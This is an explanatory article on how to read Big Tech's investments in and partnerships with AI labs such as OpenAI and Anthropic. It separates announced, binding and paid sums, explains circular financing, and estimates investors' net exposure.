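# Big Tech investments in AI labs as evidence of expected returns: how to read partnerships and minority stakes

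## What the investments are and what people infer from them

Since 2019 a few of the world's largest technology companies have put more than $100 billion into AI labs, the companies that train the leading AI models. Most of the money has gone to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude. Most of the investors also supply the labs. Microsoft, Amazon and Google run the biggest cloud businesses, which rent out computing over the internet, and Nvidia designs the chips that do much of the labs' computing. Observers often reason that such rich and well-informed companies would not spend this much unless they expected enormous profits or very capable AI. How strongly the deals support that conclusion depends on their terms, which are unusual.

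Microsoft was the first of these companies to invest. It has backed OpenAI since 2019 and held 27% of it after OpenAI became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. Later investors have diluted that stake. Siegler (2026), in *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, estimated it at about 23% in March 2026, with Nvidia holding about 4% and SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, 13%. Amazon has roughly 5% of OpenAI, according to a Financial Times report cited in Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*. Anthropic's ownership is easier to establish, because the company had to publish a prospectus when it listed on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, reported from the prospectus that Amazon holds 14.6% and Google 13.4%. Microsoft and Nvidia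 also invested in Anthropic, so Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia each own part of both labs.

### Why suppliers became shareholders

AI labs need computing power both to train models and to run them. Training adjusts billions of numbers using enormous amounts of text and other data. Running the finished model, called inference, takes more computing each time a customer asks it something. Both require specialised chips in data centres with fast networks, cooling and a great deal of power. One cloud provider wrote in an internal document that the quality of AI models now depended mostly on how much computing went into training them, according to *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff study by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition regulator. In April 2024 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said training a leading model cost close to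 $1 billion and expected that to reach $5 billion to $10 billion within two years.

Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, about 55% of its $16.3 billion in revenue, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. OpenAI is on course to spend about $45 billion more cash than it takes in this year, according to people familiar with its finances cited in AktienCheck's *OpenAI verbrennt 45 Milliarden Dollar* (2026). OpenAI has not confirmed the figure.

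Few investors can cover gaps of that size. The cloud companies can, and they can also supply the computing power the labs are short of. Amazon, Google and Microsoft each design AI chips that labs can rent only through the designer's own cloud, not buy. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), which announced $110 billion of new investment that February, lists the company's needs as "compute, distribution, and capital". A large cloud provider sells compute, has capital, and can help with distribution because businesses already buy their software through it. About 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which keep a fee on each sale.

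A leading AI lab is one of the largest customers a supplier such as Amazon or Nvidia could win. An investment by either company is therefore harder to interpret than one by a pension fund, which profits only if the shares do well.

### The kinds of deal and the terms in them

A minority stake is ownership of less than half of a company. The investor gains if the lab's value rises and can lose no more than it paid. A cloud partnership is a supply contract in which the lab agrees to use a provider's computing, often at a discount, and may also help the provider design chips or let it resell the lab's models. The provider earns money from the contract even if the lab's shares don't rise in value. In an acquisition, the buyer takes on the whole company, including its future losses. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, reportedly for more than $500 million, and that team now builds Google's Gemini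 models. Since 2024, large firms have also made licence-and-hire deals, in which they hire a lab's leading staff and license its technology without buying the company. Microsoft's deal with Inflection was an early example.

Stakes in AI labs usually come with partnerships. On the day OpenAI announced investments of $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion from Nvidia, it also announced that it would partner with Amazon and get computing from Nvidia. A headline that reports only the investment therefore leaves out part of the deal.

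A share is a portion of a company's ownership. It entitles the holder to the same portion of any dividends, and of the price if someone buys the company. Shares usually carry votes, but the ones Amazon and Google hold in Anthropic do not. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing that began its listing, describes a class of non-voting stock held mainly by "strategic business partners". These shares generally become ordinary voting shares when the holder sells them to an outsider.

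A valuation is the price of one share multiplied by the number of shares. OpenAI's new investors agreed to a valuation of $730 billion before their investment. They put in $122 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026), which brought the valuation to $852 billion. Nvidia's $30 billion bought 30/852 of the company, or about 3.5%. The new investors together bought only about 14% of OpenAI, and nobody offered $852 billion for all of it.

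A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares on agreed terms. Amazon lent Anthropic money in this form in 2023 and 2024, at exchange prices of about $2.09 and $5.05 a share, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). Anthropic's shares went on sale at $83. At that price, a lender who had put in $1 billion at $5.05 could exchange the loan for about 198 million shares worth some $16.4 billion. Had Anthropic failed, the same lender would have had a claim on its remaining assets ahead of shareholders. Lending on those terms takes less confidence than buying the shares outright. Notes also make ownership figures harder to interpret, because Amazon has kept some of its notes and converting them all would raise its holding from 14.6% to 23.6%.

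A cloud commitment is a lab's contract to spend a set sum on a provider's computing. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, "regardless of actual usage", and must pay the difference if it spends less, as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO* explains. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* puts Anthropic's long-term purchase commitments and leases, mostly for computing, at $900.9 billion. Anthropic owes part of that to its own shareholders.

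Capital expenditure is spending on long-lived assets, here mostly data centres and chips. Amazon's spending on data centres for Anthropic is capital expenditure, but its purchase of Anthropic shares is not, so the two sums appear in different places in its accounts.

### The inference and the doubt

The strongest argument for reading these investments as evidence of expected returns is that the cloud companies know things outsiders don't. The FTC staff found that the partnerships gave them confidential data on the labs' finances and the performance of their models. One provider looked at weekly revenue trends, and one described its partnership as a "crystal ball" for future infrastructure needs. The cloud companies also build competing models, so they can judge how hard the labs' work is to copy. They have risked their own cash and invested again at much higher prices, as Google did when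 it bought another $10 billion of Anthropic at the full listing price. *Why Big Tech Companies Are Racing to Fund OpenAI*, a sceptical column in The Information written shortly before the February round closed, called the sums senseless but conceded: "Maybe the companies making these investments see something I don't." It suggested they might think $730 billion was a bargain, since OpenAI would only have to triple in value to reach about $2 trillion.

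The same column gave other, less flattering explanations. One is that the investors are buying customers. OpenAI had agreed to purchase $250 billion of services from Microsoft's cloud and $38 billion from Amazon's, so part of what such companies invest may return to them as sales, an arrangement called circular financing. FTC staff found signs of this motive in the investors' own documents. One provider put the lab's large cloud commitment at the top of its reasons for a partnership. One also reasoned that the risk was small because it could resell the equipment it built for the lab or use it itself.

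In Axios' *Why the Big Tech's "circular funding" for AI*, from October 2025, HSBC strategist Max Kettner calls the practice "the nature of business" and points out that Walmart spends money on suppliers who are also its customers. That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks the practice improper. But if investing in one's customers is ordinary business, such an investment is weak evidence that the investor expects extraordinary returns.

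The other explanation is that the stakes are insurance. Siegler calls them "clear hedges" on the investors' own AI work and an attempt to counter their competitors' deals. The FTC's documents fit this explanation: one cloud provider wanted a "bridge" until its own model became competitive, and one wanted to keep a major lab from training only on a competitor's chips. The documents are anonymous and stop in September 2024, when Google's publicly reported investment in Anthropic was about $2.55 billion, so they are good evidence about the early deals but weaker evidence about the tens of billions that followed.

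### Four beliefs behind one deal

Much of the argument over these investments comes from treating several different beliefs as one. A company that buys into a lab may believe that the lab's shares will rise, that demand for computing will grow whichever lab buys it, or that AI will reach some level of capability, such as AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most cognitive work). Or it may believe only that a rival might get there first, and that being left out would cost more than the stake.

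An example with invented numbers shows how much these can differ. A cloud provider owns a tenth of a lab. The lab builds an AI that does a piece of legal work customers will pay $40 for, and each job uses $1 of the provider's computing. If no other lab can match it, the lab sells a billion jobs a year and makes a profit of $39 billion. The provider's share of that profit is $3.9 billion, and it also sells $1 billion of computing.

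Suppose that several labs match the AI within months. The price falls to $1.10, and customers buy 20 billion jobs. All the labs together make $2 billion in profit, so the provider's tenth of one lab's profit is at most $200 million. But if the provider hosts all of them, its computing sales have risen to $20 billion. Although the AI is as capable as before, anyone who bought the lab's shares at a price that assumed $39 billion a year has lost nearly all of their investment. The provider may be doing very well, and the customers have gained the most.

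Something like the second case is partly under way. Prices for AI text processing fell 97% between the end of 2024 and October 2026, according to Morningstar data in Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, and freely downloadable models trail the best closed ones by about four months. Malik Ahmed Khan, an analyst at Morningstar, argues that even a 90% price cut would not shrink total spending on AI if usage keeps growing at its current pace. If he is right, the companies that rent out the chips would benefit. The labs still have some pricing power. Anthropic took nearly two-thirds of the spending on one developer platform where open models handled more than half of the text, and it made its first operating profit, close to $1 billion, in the second quarter of 2026.

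An investor can just as easily hold one of the other beliefs without the rest. A lab's shares can rise without its models improving if it finds enough new customers for the models it already has. Demand for computing can grow even if a particular lab fails, because its customers will move to another lab that rents similar chips. And a company can invest because it fears a rival without expecting the lab to succeed, just as people insure their houses without expecting a fire.

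Even investment terms tied to AI capability may be weak evidence of what the investor expects. Amazon made $35 billion of its $50 billion investment in OpenAI conditional on OpenAI either going public or reaching a technological milestone. Because Amazon pays that money only if one of these happens, it could agree to the terms without thinking either was likely.

Belief in an AI lab's value as an investment is separable from belief in its demand for cloud services, but both can prove wrong together. OpenAI ended November 2026 with annualised revenue of about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its own forecast, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in International Business Times' *Microsoft Shares Slide 3%*. Microsoft's shares fell about 3% the next day. Weak sales at OpenAI reduce both the value of Microsoft's stake and the demand for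 its cloud, so a company that holds a stake in its own customer is to some extent making the same bet twice.

Working out what can be inferred from a particular deal therefore takes several steps. The first is to separate what the investor promised from what it has paid. The second is to subtract the money that comes back as cloud and chip sales. The third is to calculate the break-even probability, the lowest chance of success at which the remaining outlay is worthwhile. That figure will overstate the investor's optimism if the investor also had strategic reasons to buy, and antitrust law may have determined whether it took a minority stake or the whole company. Acquisitions and licence-and-hire deals need separate analysis. The result can then be checked against the contracts and internal documents, the investor's capital expenditure, market prices, and later gains and losses.

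## Finding out what was promised and what was paid

Amazon promised OpenAI $50 billion on 27 February 2026. It had paid $15 billion by the end of March and might never have to pay the rest. The two figures support very different conclusions about how much Amazon was willing to risk. A ledger can keep them separate, with columns for what the companies announced, what the investor is legally bound to pay, what it has paid, and the condition on the rest.

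### Filling in the columns

The announced figure usually comes from a press release, often with "up to" in front of it. The companies may have signed only a letter of intent, which sets out a plan and an agreement to negotiate a contract but does not normally oblige either side to complete the deal.

The binding figure has to come from a signed contract. Companies listed in the US must report important contracts to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the markets regulator, usually within four business days, on a form called an 8-K. Options and tranches make the binding figure harder to work out. An option gives its holder the right, but not the duty, to buy shares on agreed terms. A tranche is an instalment that the investor pays separately, often after one party reaches a milestone such as opening a data centre. Either the lab or the investor may hold the option or have to reach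 the milestone, so it helps to check which.

The best sources for what was paid are the investor's quarterly and annual reports, especially the footnotes on shares that do not trade on an exchange. The value listed there for a stake can differ from what the investor paid. At the end of March 2026 Amazon recorded its Anthropic notes and shares at $74.2 billion, having paid $8 billion for them. Payment dates also need checking. Calcbench's *Amazon Offers Glimpse Into AI Investments* (2026), a useful guide to reading these footnotes, puts the whole $8 billion in the last quarter of 2025, although Amazon had paid it over more than two years. A lab's prospectus describes the same contracts from the lab's side, including money the lab can still call on.

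### Amazon's $50 billion for OpenAI

OpenAI said that Amazon's remaining $35 billion would come "in the coming months when certain conditions are met", as The Decoder reported, but did not specify the conditions. Amazon's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), filed the same day, says that OpenAI must either list in the US or meet specified milestones, one of which is reportedly AGI. Amazon's commitment lapses if it has not paid by 31 December 2028, so the money could arrive almost three years after the announcement. OpenAI has since postponed its listing until 2027, according to Hindustan Times.

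The contract also gives Amazon the option to buy any of the shares earlier, while OpenAI has Amazon's conditional promise to buy. If OpenAI lists before certain conditions are met, Amazon must buy the listed shares at the price from the February round. If the shares have doubled in value by then, Amazon pays $35 billion for shares worth $70 billion. If they have halved, it must still pay $35 billion, for shares worth $17.5 billion. Amazon could lose a lot of money, but only if a listing or a milestone obliges it to buy.

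The ledger also helps check other people's figures, such as press reports that put Amazon's stake in OpenAI at roughly 5%. At a valuation of $852 billion, $15 billion buys only about 1.8%, while $50 billion buys about 5.9%. Either Amazon has bought more shares since March or the 5% includes shares it has only promised to buy. Readers can check which in the same note of Amazon's later quarterly reports.

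### Amazon and Anthropic: three totals for one investment

Amazon's investment in Anthropic could reach at most $33 billion, judging by Amazon's own filings, but adding up the figures in press summaries of Anthropic's prospectus can give $48 billion. NDTV Profit, for example, reports that Amazon has invested $13 billion since 2023, has an option to invest another $20 billion, and has agreed to provide up to $15 billion in financing, in tranches of $5 billion tied to computing milestones.

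In its report for the quarter ending in March, Amazon (2026) disclosed that it had put $8 billion into Anthropic's convertible notes between 2023 and 2025, and another $5 billion into non-voting shares after the quarter ended, for a total of $13 billion. It had also agreed to make up to $20 billion more available. Amazon had an option to put up to $5 billion into Anthropic's future funding rounds, but anything it invested that way would reduce the $20 billion by the same amount. The most Amazon could pay was therefore $33 billion.

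Amazon's next quarterly report showed that it put $10 billion into Anthropic shares between April and June, according to Newsquawk's *Amazon (AMZN) invested USD 10bln in Anthropic non-voting preferred stock*. That would include the $5 billion already disclosed, and the other $5 billion probably came from the $20 billion option. If so, Amazon had paid $18 billion and $15 billion of the option remained, which matches the financing figure in the press summary. The total is still $33 billion. Adding the $20 billion to the $15 billion would count $15 billion twice.

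This reconciliation is an inference, and it doesn't fully fit the dates, because a prospectus published in October should have counted all $18 billion as invested. The "$13 billion" may be the amount invested when the two companies signed the agreement in April.

The press summary and Amazon's filing also differ on who has to reach the milestones. The press summary names Anthropic, but under the terms in the filing, the money becomes available as Amazon delivers computing capacity, and Anthropic then decides whether to draw it. The filing is the safer source, because Amazon is a party to the contract and legally answerable for what it files. If Anthropic had to hit targets, each tranche would show that it was succeeding. But Amazon made its judgement about Anthropic when it signed, and under the terms it disclosed, a later payment shows that Amazon has built data centres and that Anthropic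 wants the cash.

Now that Anthropic has listed, it can no longer draw this money as a loan and must issue ordinary shares in exchange. It has 30 months from the listing to use the facility, until about May 2029.

### Nvidia's "up to $100 billion"

NVIDIA (2025) announced a letter of intent with OpenAI on 22 September 2025. OpenAI would build at least 10 gigawatts of data centres with Nvidia's systems (a gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor), and Nvidia "intends to invest up to $100 billion" as each gigawatt came into use, starting in the second half of 2026. The companies expected to finalise the details within weeks. Roytburg (2025), in *Nvidia CFO admits the $100 billion OpenAI megadeal ‘still’ isn’t signed*, reported that Nvidia's shares rose 4% on the news and that analysts thought the deal could bring in as much as $500 billion in revenue. When the deal was announced,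 none of the $100 billion was binding or had been paid.

The figures were still zero ten weeks later. "We still haven't completed a definitive agreement," Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, told investors on 2 December. She added that Nvidia's sales outlook did not include the deal. Nvidia's quarterly report warned that there was "no assurance" the investment would happen, and gave the same warning about a planned $10 billion investment in Anthropic. Companies often include such warnings as a legal precaution, so the warning alone would have meant little, but Kress was directly answering a question about how much of the deal was certain.

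On 1 February 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters that the $100 billion "was never a commitment" and that Nvidia would invest "one step at a time" (Fortune, 2026). Later that month Nvidia wrote in *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*, part of its annual report, that it was still "finalizing" an agreement and gave no assurance that it would complete one. In early March Huang announced that Nvidia had finalised a $30 billion investment in OpenAI. He said $100 billion was "probably not in the cards" because OpenAI was going public, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang*.

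Even the $30 billion did not all arrive at once. In the quarter to 26 April, Nvidia put $18.6 billion into all private companies and infrastructure funds combined, so at least $11.4 billion of OpenAI's money was still to come. Nvidia had another $27 billion of investment commitments outstanding, "subject to certain contingencies". Its next quarterly report put net additions to private holdings at $31 billion for the six months to 26 July. Nvidia does not split these figures by company, but the $31 billion would cover OpenAI's full $30 billion only if almost none of it had gone to anyone else.

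In August Nvidia took on a much larger exposure to OpenAI by agreeing to guarantee up to $105 billion in connection with data centres OpenAI will lease, according to Nvidia's remarks in a summary by Jon Peddie Research. Nvidia pays if OpenAI cannot. The guarantees take effect in phases, the first expected in Nvidia's 2029 financial year, which begins in early 2028, and they shrink as OpenAI pays its rent. A guarantee like this does not appear in a list of investments, though it can cost more than an investment. It also gives Nvidia no share of OpenAI's profits, so Nvidia must have another motive, such as selling chips.

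### The other deals

Microsoft announced its first investment in OpenAI, of $1 billion, in 2019. It invested another $2 billion in 2021 without announcing the amount. In January 2023 it announced a "multibillion dollar" investment, which press reports put at $10 billion. Press reports put its contribution to OpenAI's October 2024 funding round at under $1 billion. Microsoft's report for the quarter ending September 2025 put its total commitments at $13 billion, of which it had paid $11.6 billion, leaving $1.4 billion unpaid nearly three years after the largest announcement.

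Google had already invested a few billion dollars in Anthropic when it committed up to $40 billion more in April 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that $10 billion of this was immediate and $30 billion depended on milestones. NDTV Profit reported that Google could also buy up to $10 billion of shares at Anthropic's listing, and that doing so would reduce the $20 billion of convertible notes Anthropic could still issue to Google by up to the same amount. Google bought the full $10 billion in November, but this seems to have replaced money it had already agreed to provide, so it may not have raised the total. If so, Google has paid at least $20 billion under the agreement, and perhaps $10 billion of notes remain. It is unclear whether Google has paid the other $10 billion, though it may have done so between April and October.

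In November 2025 Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion. In March 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the $10 billion would probably be its last investment in the company. Eight months later Nvidia agreed to buy $10 billion of shares in a private sale at Anthropic's listing, according to Sostav's *Amazon и Google получат почти 30% Anthropic после IPO*, which summarises a TechCrunch report. Technology companies bought $26 billion of shares in this sale, including $10 billion bought by Google and $6 billion shared by Microsoft and four other companies.

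| Deal | Announced | Binding | Paid | Condition on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–OpenAI | $1bn (2019), $2bn (2021), $10bn (2023) | $13bn | $11.6bn by September 2025 | Further instalments |
| Amazon–Anthropic | $8bn (2023–24), up to $25bn (April 2026) | Up to $33bn | Probably $18bn by June 2026 | Amazon delivers computing and Anthropic draws the money |
| Google–Anthropic | About $2.55bn by 2024, up to $40bn (April 2026) | $10bn at once, the rest conditional | At least $20bn of the $40bn | Milestones |
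| Microsoft–Anthropic | Up to $5bn (November 2025) | Not clear | Not clear, but it bought more in November 2026 | Not public |
| Nvidia–Anthropic | Up to $10bn (November 2025) | Nothing certain at first | Not clear, but it agreed to buy $10bn in November 2026 | Not public |
| Amazon–OpenAI | $50bn (February 2026) | $15bn, plus $35bn if a condition is met | $15bn by March 2026 | OpenAI lists in the US or meets milestones by the end of 2028 |
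| Nvidia–OpenAI | Up to $100bn (September 2025), then $30bn | Nothing, then $30bn | At most $18.6bn by April 2026 | "Certain contingencies" |

### What an unused option or unmet condition shows

When an investor has an option to buy shares at a fixed price, unspent money is usually not a sign of doubt. Suppose Amazon were certain that OpenAI's shares would double by 2028. Buying $35 billion of them now or just before the deadline would get it the same shares at the same price, but waiting would let it earn interest on the money and learn more about OpenAI. Amazon would therefore wait whether it was optimistic or pessimistic. The choice becomes informative near the deadline, when an investor that lets the option lapse probably thinks the shares are worth less than the agreed price.

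Google's option at Anthropic's listing was different because it let Google exchange notes for shares at the price the public paid. With no discount, Google had little reason to use the option unless it thought the shares were worth about $83 each or preferred shares to the notes it would give up. Exchanging notes at the public price is better evidence of belief in the shares than an early investor's cheap notes.

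A promise whose condition depends on the lab or on construction is even weaker evidence of the investor's expectations while that condition remains unmet. Amazon's promise to invest $35 billion in OpenAI shows only that Amazon was willing to own the shares at February's price if OpenAI went public or met a milestone. If neither happens, Amazon will keep the money even if its view of OpenAI hasn't changed.

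Cuts to headline figures need the same care. Nvidia replaced its $100 billion plan to invest in OpenAI with a $30 billion deal, but the smaller deal is probably the stronger evidence that Nvidia wanted to own part of OpenAI. Kumar's *Why Nvidia scrapped its $100 bn OpenAI deal for a $30bn investment* explains, citing the Financial Times, that the original plan was for ten instalments of $10 billion. Nvidia would have paid them as data centres opened, so it might have owed only $10 billion by the end of 2026. The new deal was a real contract to buy up to $30 billion of shares outright, and it did not depend on OpenAI first installing Nvidia's chips.

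An investor's expected outlay is the unconditional money plus the conditional money multiplied by the chance that the investor will have to pay it. If that chance is 50%, Amazon's expected outlay on OpenAI is $15 billion plus half of $35 billion, or $32.5 billion. At 90% it is $46.5 billion. Using the full $50 billion assumes that the listing or the milestone is certain, which Amazon has never said.

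## Counting the money that returns to the investor

OpenAI rents computing from Amazon, so some of the $15 billion Amazon has paid for OpenAI's shares will come back to it as cloud revenue, an arrangement called circular financing. The net cost to Amazon depends on what it spends to supply the computing and on what it had to build. Some critics wrongly assume that the investment cost Amazon almost nothing, while headlines about the deal usually ignore the returning money and treat the whole sum as at risk.

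### Following one dollar

Suppose Amazon pays a lab one dollar for shares and the lab spends that dollar renting Amazon's chips. Amazon has its dollar back, but it now has to supply a dollar's worth of computing. If power, staff and wear on the chips cost 70 cents, Amazon has in effect paid 70 cents for shares priced at a dollar, a 30% discount.

The deal looks better in Amazon's accounts. Amazon reports a dollar of cloud revenue and 30 cents of operating profit, but the dollar it paid for the shares isn't recorded as an expense, because Amazon has only exchanged cash for another asset. Shareholders can't tell from the rise in cloud revenue how much of the growth Amazon funded with its own investment.

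Money can also pass through Amazon twice without being circular in this sense, if it originally comes from an outside customer. When a business buys access to Claude through its Amazon account, Amazon keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic, which may then spend it on Amazon's computing. Such sales through Amazon, Google and Microsoft made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. The figure for the first nine months was about 44%, so the share must have dropped to around 40% in the third quarter.

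The fees give the cloud companies a second income from the lab at little cost. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) estimates that in 2025 they kept about $351 million of $2.16 billion in sales, or 16 cents per dollar. The rate may have risen since then. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's sales through the three clouds came to about $7.8 billion, and its fees to sales partners were $2.7 billion higher than in the first half of 2025. If the whole increase went to the clouds, they kept about 35 cents per dollar. Other partners probably took some of it, so 35 cents is better read as a ceiling.

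### Net exposure

Net exposure is what the investor would lose if the lab failed:

**Net exposure = cash invested − (profit margin × the lab's spending with the investor) + equipment built for the lab that nobody else could use**

The profit margin is the share of each dollar of sales left after the cost of supplying the service. That cost already includes wear on the equipment, so to avoid counting the same chips twice, the last term should include only the equipment cost that the lab's payments have not yet covered.

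In a hypothetical case, a cloud provider invests $10 billion in a lab. The lab spends $10 billion on the provider's cloud and then fails, leaving the provider with $2 billion of specialised equipment that it can neither resell nor use.

| | 10% margin | 50% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Cash invested | $10bn | $10bn |
| Less profit on the lab's spending | $1bn | $5bn |
| Plus equipment without another use | $2bn | $2bn |
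| Net exposure | $11bn | $7bn |

The provider has risked more than the headline investment at the low margin and much less at the high margin. The two corrections cancel out at a 20% margin, because the profit on $10 billion of spending is then $2 billion, the same as the value of the stranded equipment. In general, the money that returns reduces the investor's risk only if the profit on it exceeds the value of the stranded equipment. A press release that gives only the sizes of the investment and the cloud contract doesn't contain enough information to tell whether it does.

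Outsiders rarely know the margin on a lab's contract, and the margin on ordinary cloud customers is a poor guide to it. FTC staff found in the companies' documents that some labs got much larger discounts than the providers advertised. At the time, Google was publicly offering about 56% off some AI chips for a three-year commitment. The staff could not tell how the labs' discounts compared with those that other large customers negotiated privately.

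Anthropic might have rented the same chips from Amazon without the investment, since it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment", according to its prospectus. If so, the investment didn't produce the profit on that contract. The same is true if Amazon could have rented the chips to someone else at the same price. The formula therefore gives the largest deduction an analyst can justify, and the fair deduction may be close to zero when chips are scarce.

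### What the early contracts required

The partnerships FTC staff studied required the labs to spend a large part of the investment on the investor's cloud. The staff called this "circular spending" and said that, to a significant extent, the provider was investing by supplying computing. They described it as one way the providers may have tried to limit their potential losses. The terms are firmer evidence than this suggestion about motive, because staff could read the contracts.

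According to public reports from the time, Google had invested about $2.55 billion in Anthropic by 2024, and Anthropic had committed to spend at least $3 billion with Google. Amazon's first $4 billion investment came with a commitment from Anthropic to spend at least $4 billion with Amazon. In both cases, Anthropic promised to send back roughly as much as it received, or more.

At least one company has said publicly that its decision to invest was unconnected to its cloud contract, because different teams handled the investment and the contract negotiations. Internal documents suggested to FTC staff that several of the companies saw the two as linked. Separate teams could still work towards a shared goal, so the division of work is weak evidence that the decisions were unconnected.

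The provider that saw little risk because it could resell or reuse its equipment was in effect arguing that the last term of the formula is zero. That is reasonable if the lab fails for its own reasons, such as bad management or a weak model. But if a leading lab fails because customers are buying less AI than expected, every provider will be looking for new users for its chips at the same time. Some of the equipment is also less flexible than ordinary servers. Microsoft built a supercomputer in 2020 exclusively for OpenAI, and Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b* reports that Amazon dedicates its Rainier data centre campus to Anthropic's models. Rainier's buildings and power supply would still be useful without Anthropic.

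### Anthropic's commitments to its shareholders

The sums are now far larger, as is the gap between what the investors put in and what the lab has promised to spend. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic has promised Amazon $110.0 billion and must also spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and $44.9 billion with Microsoft by mid-2033, however little it uses.

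| Investor | Invested in Anthropic by October 2026 | Most it had agreed to add | Anthropic's minimum spending | Investment as a share of spending, if the investor pays it all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | About $18bn | $15bn | $110.0bn | 30% |
| Google | About $23bn | $20bn | $121.3bn | 35% |
| Microsoft | Up to $5bn, including any part not yet paid | None disclosed | $44.9bn | 11% |

The investment figures for Amazon and Google come from a Bloomberg report on the prospectus, published in Hindustan Times. They support the $33 billion ceiling for Amazon's investment and suggest that Google had paid the first $20 billion of its 2026 agreement before Anthropic's listing. The $20 billion in the table includes the shares Google bought at the listing. Microsoft's row leaves out the shares it bought at the listing.

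Even if all three companies invest every dollar in the table, that money will cover less than a third of Anthropic's minimum spending with them. The rest has to come from customers or other investors. In the early deals, the investment roughly equaled the committed spending, so by this measure the arrangement has become less circular as it has grown.

The formula gives a rough estimate of what Amazon gets back. Spread evenly, Anthropic's minimum spending is worth about $11 billion a year to Amazon. At a 25% margin, that is $2.75 billion of profit a year, and recovering the $18 billion Amazon had already invested would take about six and a half years. At a 10% margin, it would take more than 16 years, which is longer than the contract. So most of Amazon's stake is at risk for the first several years. Amazon also has to pay for the data centres before Anthropic starts paying rent on them.

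Amazon also has some protection on the $6.2 billion of older notes that had not yet become shares when Anthropic filed its prospectus. If the notes come due as debt, Amazon can choose to subtract what Anthropic owes from what Amazon owes Anthropic under some of their commercial contracts (Zinner 2026, *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*). Amazon collects money from customers who buy Claude through its cloud, so it may be able to keep some of that money instead of collecting cash from Anthropic, an option an ordinary lender doesn't have.

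The value of a minimum commitment depends on how easily it can be canceled. Anthropic can leave the three contracts only if the provider seriously breaches them, though it can also cancel any Microsoft capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver. Other contracts are much looser. Anthropic has agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI, but either side can cancel on 90 days' notice once initial periods end in early 2027. An analyst who adds up headline commitments will therefore mix firm commitments with ones that can be canceled on short notice.

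Even a strict contract gives the provider only a right to be paid, and if Anthropic fails, its shares and its promises lose value together. Net exposure should therefore count the money a lab has spent, not the money it has promised. The risk is small for the next year, because Anthropic owed $69.8 billion for the 12 months after September and held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments before it raised any money from its listing. Its commitments for the 2030s depend on revenue it doesn't have yet.

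### Microsoft's much larger bill

Microsoft booked $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft’s AI business is booming*. That was about twice the $11.9 billion it had paid for its stake by then.

Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI is not all profit, so it doesn't show that Microsoft has already got its money back twice. The revenue includes payments for computing, payments towards the cost of developing models, and a share of OpenAI's own revenue, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft's AI revenue reportedly depends on OpenAI for 70 percent*. The revenue share costs Microsoft very little to earn, but the computing is expensive to supply. At an illustrative blended margin of 30%, the year's profit would be about $7.2 billion, or 60% of what Microsoft paid for its shares. By that estimate, Microsoft's net exposure should be falling fast.

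However, Microsoft has testified to spending more than $100 billion on the partnership, over eight times what it paid for its stake. Much of the difference presumably went on data centres and running OpenAI's computing. If only a tenth of the $100 billion went on equipment with no other use, Microsoft's net exposure would be $11.9 billion − $7.2 billion + $10 billion = $14.7 billion, more than it paid for the shares. OpenAI also owed Microsoft $6.0 billion in unpaid bills at the end of June, some of which Microsoft would lose if OpenAI failed. Counting profits from earlier years would lower the total.

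This estimate is very uncertain, but it still matters whether each term raises or lowers it. Most of the $100 billion bought things that Microsoft can use for other customers, or computing that OpenAI has already paid for, so counting all of it would overstate Microsoft's bet on OpenAI's success at eight times its stake. Counting only the revenue would make it look as if Microsoft had hardly anything at stake.

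Between September 2025 and June 2026, Microsoft paid OpenAI only about $0.3 billion for its stake, a tiny fraction of what it received from OpenAI. So OpenAI was paying Microsoft mostly with money from customers and from newer investors such as SoftBank, Amazon and Nvidia. Checking each pair of companies separately would correctly show that Microsoft isn't funding its own sales, but it would miss the possibility that a competitor is funding them.

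### Telephone equipment makers and their customers

People who worry about circular financing often point to the telecom crash of the early 2000s. Lucent, the largest American maker of telephone equipment, lent money to new phone companies so that they could buy its products. By late 2000 it had promised customers as much as $8.1 billion in loans and guarantees, roughly a quarter of its annual sales. Many borrowers had little revenue and relied on raising more money from investors. When investors stopped funding them, the borrowers couldn't repay Lucent or buy more of its equipment.

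A supplier that lends to a customer may have to give back repayments if the customer goes bankrupt. Winstar, which sold wireless internet connections to businesses, had a credit line from Lucent of up to $2 billion. It went bankrupt in April 2001 owing Lucent about $700 million. Lucent had received a $188 million repayment a few months earlier, but the courts later made it return the money for the benefit of Winstar's other creditors.

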